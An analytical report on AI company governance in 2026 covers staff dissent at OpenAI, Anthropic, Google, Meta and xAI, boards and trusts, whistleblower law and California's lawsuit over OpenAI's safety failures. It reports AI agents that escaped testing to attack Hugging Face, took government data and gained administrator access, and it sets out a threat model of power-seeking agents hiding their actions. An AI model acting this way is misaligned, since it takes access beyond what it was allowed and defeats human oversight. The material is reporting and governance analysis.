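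Apollo has the task closest to the three researchers' concerns. It will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether the models ever tried to do so, and whether OpenAI could have detected such attempts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is embarrassing.

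The rule on conversations with employees is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours. But if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had switched off a monitor for a week, and no log survived and OpenAI wouldn't confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The engineer would also have to be willing to talk a few weeks after OpenAI dismissed a colleague who says the company objected to how he communicated with METR.

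Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's September pledge of access like an employee's. Each organisation gets the access its assessment requires. That can include source code, training data and saved versions of unreleased models, but it is still less than an employee has, and an evaluator limited to the scope of the assessment may miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, not to Altman's pledge. It calls them a first phase, with longer placements to follow, so it could still keep the pledge.

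OpenAI has moved towards the researchers' second recommendation, at least in its proposals, since Pachocki's limits would depend on progress in monitoring. It has made less visible progress on the third. Mowshowitz called clear rules for working with outside organisations a key early test, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

### When staff pressure worked

Employees have won most easily when the company could give them what they wanted without changing its research or products. OpenAI could delete the exit clauses, publish a statement about a super PAC and change its position on an Illinois bill without delaying a model. Brockman's second $25 million wasn't the company's money. Leike's team, by contrast, wanted computing power that other researchers could have used, and the two employees who warned about testing wanted precautions that might have delayed a release.

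The number of people involved seems to matter too, but less than one might expect. The Superalignment team lost the dispute over computing power even though the company's chief scientist was one of its leaders. The two employees who wrote about testing were easier to ignore because executives could deal with them privately. Large numbers helped in the donation controversy, where staff could point out that it was embarrassing all of them.

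A threat to resign is strong when many people make it together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. An employee who resigns alone can no longer press for change from inside the company. Leike's departure drew attention to his complaint, but it also gave Anthropic an experienced safety researcher and left OpenAI with fewer people likely to raise the issue again. Dismissals also leave fewer people inside to press for change.

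In August and September 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and moved engineers to security. Brockman said the company had slowed several runs and gone through a very painful overhaul of its processes. It made these changes only after its agents had attacked another company, although its own employees had already warned that it was watching the models too loosely. Their warnings may still have helped, because a company that needs a fix quickly can use one its staff have already worked out.

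Private warnings probably succeed more often than the public record shows. An employee who persuades a manager to postpone a test has little reason to tell a reporter, but one who fails may eventually want people to know.

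## Conflicts inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

No board is known to have tried to remove the head of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, but people inside all four have fought with their leaders, and many who lost have left. These disputes help show whether OpenAI has more internal conflict than other AI companies or whether the public just knows more about it.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

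Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

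Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he said, but they believed no competitor would behave responsibly, so they had to get there first (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought a private company had no right to take that gamble for everybody else. In the full thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated into Turkish, he was hopeful that US companies could agree to slow down, but he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

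Four days later Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown of his own. The two men agreed about the danger and much of the remedy, but disagreed about whether someone with those beliefs should keep building AI until the remedy is in place.

Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays The Wall Street Journal. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing on. His resignation is therefore evidence of the pressures inside Anthropic, but not of a safety failure there.

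His sincerity is hard to doubt, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI as well.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

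Anthropic is not known to have punished either man, so its employees can evidently say frightening things about AI in public. But Amodei says similar things himself, so this doesn't show how much dissent he would tolerate. A senior employee publicly opposing one of his decisions would be a harder test.

Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Its spokesperson pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer contained the firm promise to pause, and called for a lawful and verifiable way for companies to coordinate the pace of their releases. The spokesperson came close to accepting Coxon's view that one company can't fix the problem alone, but didn't answer his complaint that Anthropic was racing in the meantime.

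### Other dissent at Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 to write poetry and warned that the world was in danger, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. In his letter, he described pressure to set aside one's values but named no decision he opposed. He announced his departure about two weeks before Anthropic published its rewritten safety policy, so he wasn't reacting to the publication, though he may have known about the changes in advance.

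No employee appears to have resigned publicly over the rewrite at the time. Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team, criticised it after leaving around the end of August. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that he quit partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed".

He believes good intentions led the company astray. If employees think Anthropic is the company most likely to do good, they start to see keeping it ahead as a moral duty, and any precaution that might lose it the lead as harmful. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think that pushing the frontier forward was desirable.

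*Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026) reports that his examples include the weakened promise to pause and a recent reversal on data retention. Anthropic had decided to stop offering customers the option of having no record kept of their requests, then reversed that decision. He also credits the company with admitting outside evaluators and postponing its next model.

Zarkesh thinks distrust of OpenAI has shaped Anthropic's judgement. When OpenAI published its pretraining scores, he says, people at Anthropic tended to see this as a competitive move, because if OpenAI was sincere about safety, they would have to ask whether their own racing was necessary. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* reported that he called the culture a "hive mind" while he still worked there, and that he now wants Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other. If he is right, the founders' quarrel of 2020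 has become part of the company's strategy, and people who joined years later have adopted it. But this is one former employee's interpretation of his colleagues' motives, and the founders may have had good reasons for their distrust.

Some people still at Anthropic have doubts too. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. Mills doesn't say how many of the doubters work at each company. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down even when this is costly. It cited the postponed training run, which no employee is known to have publicly opposed.

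The share listing also caused more trouble outside the company than inside. On 19 November, the day trading began, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters at Anthropic's headquarters who were demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people who said the company had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew past 5,000 people. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

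Nearly all of Anthropic's employees are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. Amodei had worried that wealth would weaken their commitment. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reported that interviewers were asking job candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the shares fell to zero. Wealth could encourage dissent, because rich employees can afford to resign, or discourage it, because their shares give them a reason to hope that the company carries on.

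Anthropic also chooses people who are likely to agree with it. Even candidates for administrative jobs have a culture interview, and the company told one applicant to read Amodei's essays first, according to Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, which relays reporting by The Washington Post. Amodei encourages staff to debate his views at a company-wide meeting he holds twice a month. But a former employee said Anthropic investigated a leak about Amodei's views on Middle Eastern funding and dismissed the person it identified as the source. Anthropic declined to comment.

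### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they reportedly insisted on an ethics board and a ban on military use. They then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. In May 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had called off the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff in April.

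Google had little reason to agree. It had paid for years of DeepMind's losses, and in 2019 its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. DeepMind responded to the report by praising its partnership with Google, and Hassabis stayed.

OpenAI's founders had argued over the same question in 2017. They could refuse Musk's terms because nobody yet owned the company, whereas DeepMind's founders had already sold theirs and could only ask Google for the terms they wanted.

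In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory. He said that combining their researchers and computing power would significantly speed up Google's progress. The merger made DeepMind even less independent of Google, but it put Hassabis in charge of far more of Google's AI research and gave him influence over its products.

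Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google a few days after the merger was announced. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. Like Coxon three years later, he warned more about the technology than about his employer, although Hinton had worked at Google for a decade.

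An earlier dispute at Google was more like OpenAI's dismissals of 2026, in that the company blamed a researcher's conduct while her supporters said the reason was the subject of her work. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who jointly led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the harms of large language models or take her name off it. Google said that the paper ignored relevant research and that the company had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter supporting her, but she did not return. Two months later Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been looking for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

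### Google's staff and military contracts

Google's employees won their first large protest over military AI. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

Later protests at Google failed. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and Google fired dozens of them for disrupting its offices. The next month nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, which they argued conflicted with Google's own principles. Google said that Nimbus was not directed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

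In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles. Hassabis co-signed the announcement, which said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. He had helped secure the original ban on military use of DeepMind's work, so he had either changed his mind or accepted what his superiors wanted. The Financial Times reported that two months later about 300 DeepMind employees in London were seeking to join a union, partly because of this decision.

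Maven was a small contract for a company of Google's size, and Google lost little by giving it up. By 2025 governments had become important customers for AI, and Google's competitors were seeking the same work. OpenAI's employees have also won when the company could give way without losing much.

### Yann LeCun leaves Meta

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, founded Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013. He believes that large language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text. He prefers "world models", which learn from video and other data to predict what will happen in the physical world.

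Zuckerberg invested heavily in language models. After a disappointing response to Llama 4, Meta's main model in the spring of 2025, he put $14.3 billion into Alexandr Wang's company, Scale AI, and hired Wang, who was 28, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. He offered some researchers from rival companies enormous pay packages to join it. LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, now formally reported to Wang.

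In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the group, including some at FAIR. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. On 19 November LeCun announced that he would leave at the end of the year and start a company to build world models, with Meta as a partner. He thanked Zuckerberg for his support.

In a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, LeCun called Wang inexperienced in research and said that many people at Meta would prefer him not to say publicly that language models were a dead end for superintelligence. His new company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March.

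This was a dispute over research direction, with some personal friction over who was in charge. It had little to do with safety. LeCun has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence, so he is less worried about AI than Wang is. He and Coxon left for nearly opposite reasons, although a headline count of senior departures would group them together.

Senior researchers at Meta signed the July 2026 letter asking for ways to slow AI development, according to Nolan. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown two months later, and none of the Meta signatories is known to have resigned in protest.

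### xAI loses its co-founders

Musk started xAI in 2023 with 11 co-founders. One of them, Kyle Kosic, had left for OpenAI by 2024. Igor Babuschkin, who had led much of the engineering, left in August 2025 to invest in start-ups and support AI safety research. He spoke warmly of Musk when he left.

Musk also combined xAI with two of his other companies. xAI bought his social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026, which gave xAI a new owner but left Musk in control. About a week after the second deal, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced about a day apart that they were leaving. That left six of the 12 founders, including Musk. So many other employees were also leaving that Axios (2026) joked in a newsletter that week about the difficulty of keeping up. By the end of March, according to press reports, Musk was the only founder left.

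Musk said that he had reorganised xAI to work faster, which meant parting with some people. In March he wrote that the company hadn't been built properly the first time and that he was rebuilding it. Co-founders who explained their departures mostly gave friendly or personal reasons. Greg Yang, for example, stepped back in January because he had Lyme disease. Musk's account suggests that he pushed some of them out over performance, but there is too little evidence to explain each departure.

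None of xAI's co-founders is known to have left over a safety dispute, and the clearest conflict about safety involved other staff. In January 2026 regulators in several countries investigated Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and of children. The next month, The Verge reported that former employees described safety at xAI as a "dead org", and that one said Musk wanted a more "unhinged" model because he equated safety with censorship. These sources were anonymous and were talking mainly about what Grok would produce for users, rather than about losing control of an AI. Musk responded to criticism that xAI lacked a safety department by saying that safety was everyone's job.

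In November 2026 Babuschkin signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a US research group, accusing Anthropic of weakening its safety commitments while using its careful image to attract investors. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) lists him among the signatories. The statement says that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, but he is not known to have singled out xAI for similar criticism.

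### Agreement or lack of power?

| Company | Main subject of the conflict | What the dissenters did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Control, honesty, safety and politics | Voted, threatened to leave together, petitioned, resigned | The board removed Altman and he returned; staff won some smaller disputes |
| Anthropic | Whether a careful company should join the race | Resigned and wrote publicly | Amodei's strategy continued, with a delay to one model |
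| Google | DeepMind's independence and military work | Negotiated, petitioned, held sit-ins | Google kept control of DeepMind and dropped its ban on weapons work |
| Meta | Research direction | LeCun resigned | Wang's group took over |
| xAI | Mostly unexplained | Co-founders left one after another | Musk stayed in control |

At Meta and xAI, a disagreement that might have reached the board at OpenAI ends in a resignation, as one would expect where a founder controls the votes. If LeCun had asked Meta's directors to choose between him and Zuckerberg, he would have had little hope of winning, and xAI's co-founders had even less chance against Musk. Resignations also attract less attention, because a person who leaves for a new job doesn't have to say why.

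But concentrated control doesn't prevent protest. Google's founders hold about half of the votes that elect the board of its parent, Alphabet, and thousands of employees have still protested. The protesters couldn't threaten Pichai's position, but they could embarrass the company and make recruiting harder. Many people have also resigned from OpenAI, where power was less concentrated. The distribution of votes seems to affect who wins a conflict more than whether one starts.

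Anthropic is the company where agreement among its people is most likely to explain why there is so little conflict. Its directors can dismiss Amodei, but no dispute is known to have reached them, and his critics on the staff share his view of AI's dangers. However, there could be just as little conflict because the company hires people who already agree, or because staff keep their objections to themselves while their shares are worth so much.

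OpenAI may also look more divided than it was, because outsiders know much more about it than about the other companies. Musk's lawsuit made public the founders' emails, Brockman's diary and Sutskever's evidence about Altman. Another company might have a similar memo about its chief executive, but outsiders wouldn't see it without a lawsuit or a leak.

Employees' silence is weak evidence of agreement. Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, chose which memories to share in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) partly to respect the confidentiality agreements he had signed. He complains of how little the public knows about the inner workings of AI companies and hopes that former colleagues will fill in the rest. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some departing employees had signed promises not to disparage it, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised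 safety concerns. Many employees at other companies also have confidentiality agreements, and researchers who want another job in such a small industry have a reason to leave politely.

Even employees who sincerely agree with their company may have had little chance to test their opinions. Zarkesh says few people leave Anthropic, and he realised only after leaving how much his colleagues' shared assumptions had shaped his own.

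## Whether a board, a trust or the law can restrain a company's head

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body with considerable legal powers that is meant to protect the public. Neither is publicly known to have stopped a model, so the evidence on whether they would work comes mainly from their rules and from the OpenAI board's failure to keep Altman out in 2023.

### OpenAI's restructuring of 2025

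OpenAI restructured because investors wanted ordinary shares, without the 2019 cap on their returns. In December 2024 the company proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. A $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank could also shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathleen Jennings and Rob Bonta, could block the plan because OpenAI's parent was a Delaware charity based in California. Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf and can sue one that gives away its assets or abandons its purpose. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. In September, Jennings and Bonta told OpenAI's board that the plan was still "subject to review" and urged the company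 to "amplify safety", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* Their letter cited reports linking chatbot conversations to suicides, so they were more concerned with ChatGPT's users than with superintelligence.

They let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October 2025. The Foundation kept its power to appoint the directors of the business, and OpenAI accepted several further conditions:

1. On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' returns.
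2. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
3. The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the business but may attend its meetings and see its papers.
4. Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must be people who don't sit on the board of the business.
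5. OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The first condition is stricter than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations, which lets directors weigh safety against profit. If delaying a release by three months would cost shareholders $5 billion and slightly reduce the risk of a disaster, directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could decide that the reduction wasn't worth the money. OpenAI's directors aren't allowed to consider the $5 billion. They could still approve the release if they thought the risk was already low, or that the mission required OpenAI to stay ahead, and an outsider would struggle to prove that money had influenced them.

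The Foundation gave up its claim to profits above the caps. In exchange it received its 26% stake and a right to more shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years. It therefore gains financially when the company it oversees grows quickly.

### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and the committee gained the power to delay releases. It isn't clear whether the committee had any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra two years later. A committee can be effective without using a veto, because managers who expect a refusal will fix a model before submitting it. But outsiders couldn't tell such a committee from one that approved everything.

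Some dangers also arise before release, when a power over releases can't prevent them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in a test. The committee oversees development too, so it could have demanded better monitoring, but only if someone had told it that the monitoring was poor. The two employees who warned OpenAI about the monitoring had written to top executives.

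Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so he has helped oversee both companies. His appointment helps OpenAI meet the condition about separate directors, as long as he stays off the board of the business.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, though he stressed that these were subjective estimates.

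Christiano thinks AI could take over AI research completely in anywhere from several months to several years. Six months of recursive self-improvement could then bring more progress in algorithms than all the years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. Developers train agents to get as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He considers recent incidents evidence that this danger is more than theoretical. If companies build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently and says most people could die.

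Christiano joined because he believes OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He thinks international coordination will eventually be necessary, but that a single developer can slow down when it needs to, publish evidence about its risks and work towards shared standards. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify from outside. By that standard, his appointment proves little so far, but it gives the committee a member who can assess technical claims himself and whose resignation would be hard for OpenAI to explain away.

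### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes its four directors on Anthropic's board through a single Class T share, which pays no dividends. The trustees choose their own successors. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's customers and investors asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

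Anthropic's rules let its investors elect a director, which might have helped at OpenAI, where Microsoft had no vote and learned of the dismissal from outside the board. But Anthropic's directors, like OpenAI's, can't make employees stay.

The Trust was also slow to use its main power, electing directors. Jay Kreps, a director it had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. In a tie, Amodei could cast the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest, so for about five months the Trust's directors could not outvote the others.

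Few of the trustees are known for work on alignment. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust, comes from global health. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, as a trustee. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Bernanke knows how institutions fail under pressure, which may help him question executives, but he would need someone else to tell him whether a model was deceiving its testers.

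Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, because it considered the Trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct it. Loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. The certificate required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The notice would give the trustees time to act through their directors.

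### What the founders' votes change

The Trust kept its four board seats when Anthropic listed in November 2026. The founders have 50.1% of the votes for the other three, so public shareholders can't elect anyone the founders oppose. As Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out, any four of the seven founders can direct the special Class F share, so Dario and Daniela Amodei would need two other founders to agree with them.

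Press figures for the founders' ownership differ partly because the company has several kinds of shares. According to the prospectus, each founder holds about 3.2% of the Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, after the offering. Together the seven hold about 22% of that class, but a reported 10% of the whole company, because the larger total includes non-voting shares held by Google and Amazon. Each founder's own shares carry about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express. If all seven vote together, they have about 61%.

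Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on a few special matters, and these votes are allotted almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The trustees are safe as long as one of the two groups supports them, and the power to overrule them could be useful if they made a serious mistake. But if a popular chief executive wanted to go ahead with something the trustees wanted to stop, the founders and employees might well both side with him, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023.

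The founders' special share will eventually expire. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds the share, and this lasts 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which make it harder for a hostile buyer to replace them quickly. Mowshowitz expects the share to last well past the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world.

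Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the Trust's majority, and exempts such companies from some rules on independent directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The Trust was created to be independent of management, but its majority has made it easier for her to influence who joins the board.

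### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Directors can restrain a chief executive only if they know what the company is doing. In 2023 OpenAI's directors relied on Altman for much of this information, though they did not trust him. Embedded evaluators could give a board another source of information, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them. These evaluators cannot stop a release, so they help a board only if their findings reach it in time.

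Employees are the other source. SB 53, a 2025 California law, forbids large AI developers from punishing certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. These staff may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the authority to act. Large developers must also let staff report anonymously and regularly brief their directors on these reports.

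The protection covers only employees whose work is to assess or manage these risks, so a pretraining researcher like Jacob Coxon would probably have to rely on more general laws, which mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. It also doesn't cover giving information to a private organisation such as METR, so OpenAI could dismiss a researcher for sharing too much with an evaluator without necessarily breaking SB 53, even if the researcher was worried about a catastrophe. Anthropic's employees gained some protection when the company listed, because federal law forbids listed companies from retaliating against staff who report suspected securities fraud. They could use that protection if they thought Anthropic had misled investors about safety.

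### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, a year after allowing its restructuring. He relied on consumer protection and public nuisance law rather than his powers over charities. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and endangered it by testing models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

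In a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI itself had reported these incidents to his office as cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

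OpenAI disputes the allegations. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state appeared to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Other companies' models have also escaped from tests, but that doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI knew its monitoring was inadequate. The emails from its two employees could matter a lot if the case goes to trial. Still, Pusateri's complaint points to a real risk that other companies may report less if a company's own reports become evidence against it.

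The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The two named defendants are the Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each of two million misled Californians, the penalty would be $10 billion. No court has ruled on any of this. Altman is not a named defendant, and a victory for the state would not remove him.

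California also has a financial reason to be lenient with AI companies, though Bonta still sued. The Los Angeles Times reported that companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

The possibility of paying damages might make a company more careful, and insurers often demand precautions before they will cover a risk. But Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much damage that the company couldn't get insurance for it, according to International Business Times. No insurer would then have a reason to inspect the company's precautions against the worst outcomes.

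### Whether profit wears these structures down

Helen Toner argues that safety can't depend on trusting one person. In May 2024, she and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to dismiss Altman, wrote in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wanted governments to regulate AI companies.

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described one way this pressure works, which they called "amoral drift". Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 because it delays risky products, and would be worth $120 if it stopped delaying them. A buyer offers $110. A small shareholder who cares about safety knows that her few shares won't decide the outcome, so she may as well take the extra $10. If most shareholders reason this way, the buyer gets control and makes $10 a share by dropping precautions that most of the former owners wanted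 to keep.

A 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and doubted that their unusual structures would withstand the profit motive. The events of 2023 support that doubt. OpenAI's directors gave way to people whose money and work the company could not replace, even though nobody bought the company.

Founder control protects a company well against a buyer. Someone who acquired every Class A share in Anthropic would still have only 49.9% of the general vote and no say over the Trust's seats. Anthropic told investors that its founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders also check each other to some extent. The Straits Times contrasted Anthropic's plan, which spreads power among seven people, with SpaceX's, which concentrates it in Musk. But the seven may not disagree when it matters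 most, because they left OpenAI together, have stayed united since, and each held about $20 billion in shares at the offering price.

Voting rights also don't free founders from their company's financial obligations. Most of Anthropic's cloud contracts are noncancelable, and the company must pay for much of the capacity even if it doesn't use it. If Anthropic held a model back for six months, it would lose revenue and still owe that money. The founders could accept the loss, and no shareholder could stop them, but lenders and suppliers would still expect payment.

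### A release that a safety committee opposes

Suppose the head of each company wants to release a new model on Friday, and a safety committee thinks the model is too dangerous.

At OpenAI, the committee can order the company to hold the model back, and Altman has no authority to overrule it. He could try to persuade the Foundation's board, on which he sits, to change the committee's members or its powers, but OpenAI would have to warn the attorneys general about a major change. If he released the model anyway, the board of OpenAI Group could dismiss him, and the Foundation could replace any directors who refused to act. As in 2023, employees and investors might then side with Altman against the directors.

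Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee isn't known to have a veto, so the two would need at least two more votes for a majority on the seven-member board. Their most obvious allies are the other two directors elected by the Trust. If all four agreed, they could block the release by four votes to three and dismiss Amodei if he ignored them. If the Trust's fourth seat were empty, the vote could be tied at three each, and Amodei would decide under the rules that applied in early October. The Trust could prevent that by filling the seat, though its choice for one of its four seats is partly restricted.

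Meta isn't known to have a board committee with the power to stop a release. If a committee objected, Zuckerberg could go ahead anyway. The full board could order him to wait, but he has about 60% of the shareholder votes and could replace the directors who opposed him.

| Company | Who could stop the release on Friday | How the head could still get his way |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety and Security Committee | By persuading the Foundation's board to change the committee, or by winning over staff and investors |
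| Anthropic | Four of the seven directors | By keeping one of the Trust's directors on his side, or through the founders and employees overruling the Trust |
| Meta | The board, in form | By replacing the directors |

Under SB 53, California could fine any of the three companies up to $1 million per violation for breaking its published safety framework, but the law gives the state no power to approve models before release. Bonta could ask a judge for an emergency order if he learned of the danger in time, but the order could not recall the model's weights if Meta had already published them.
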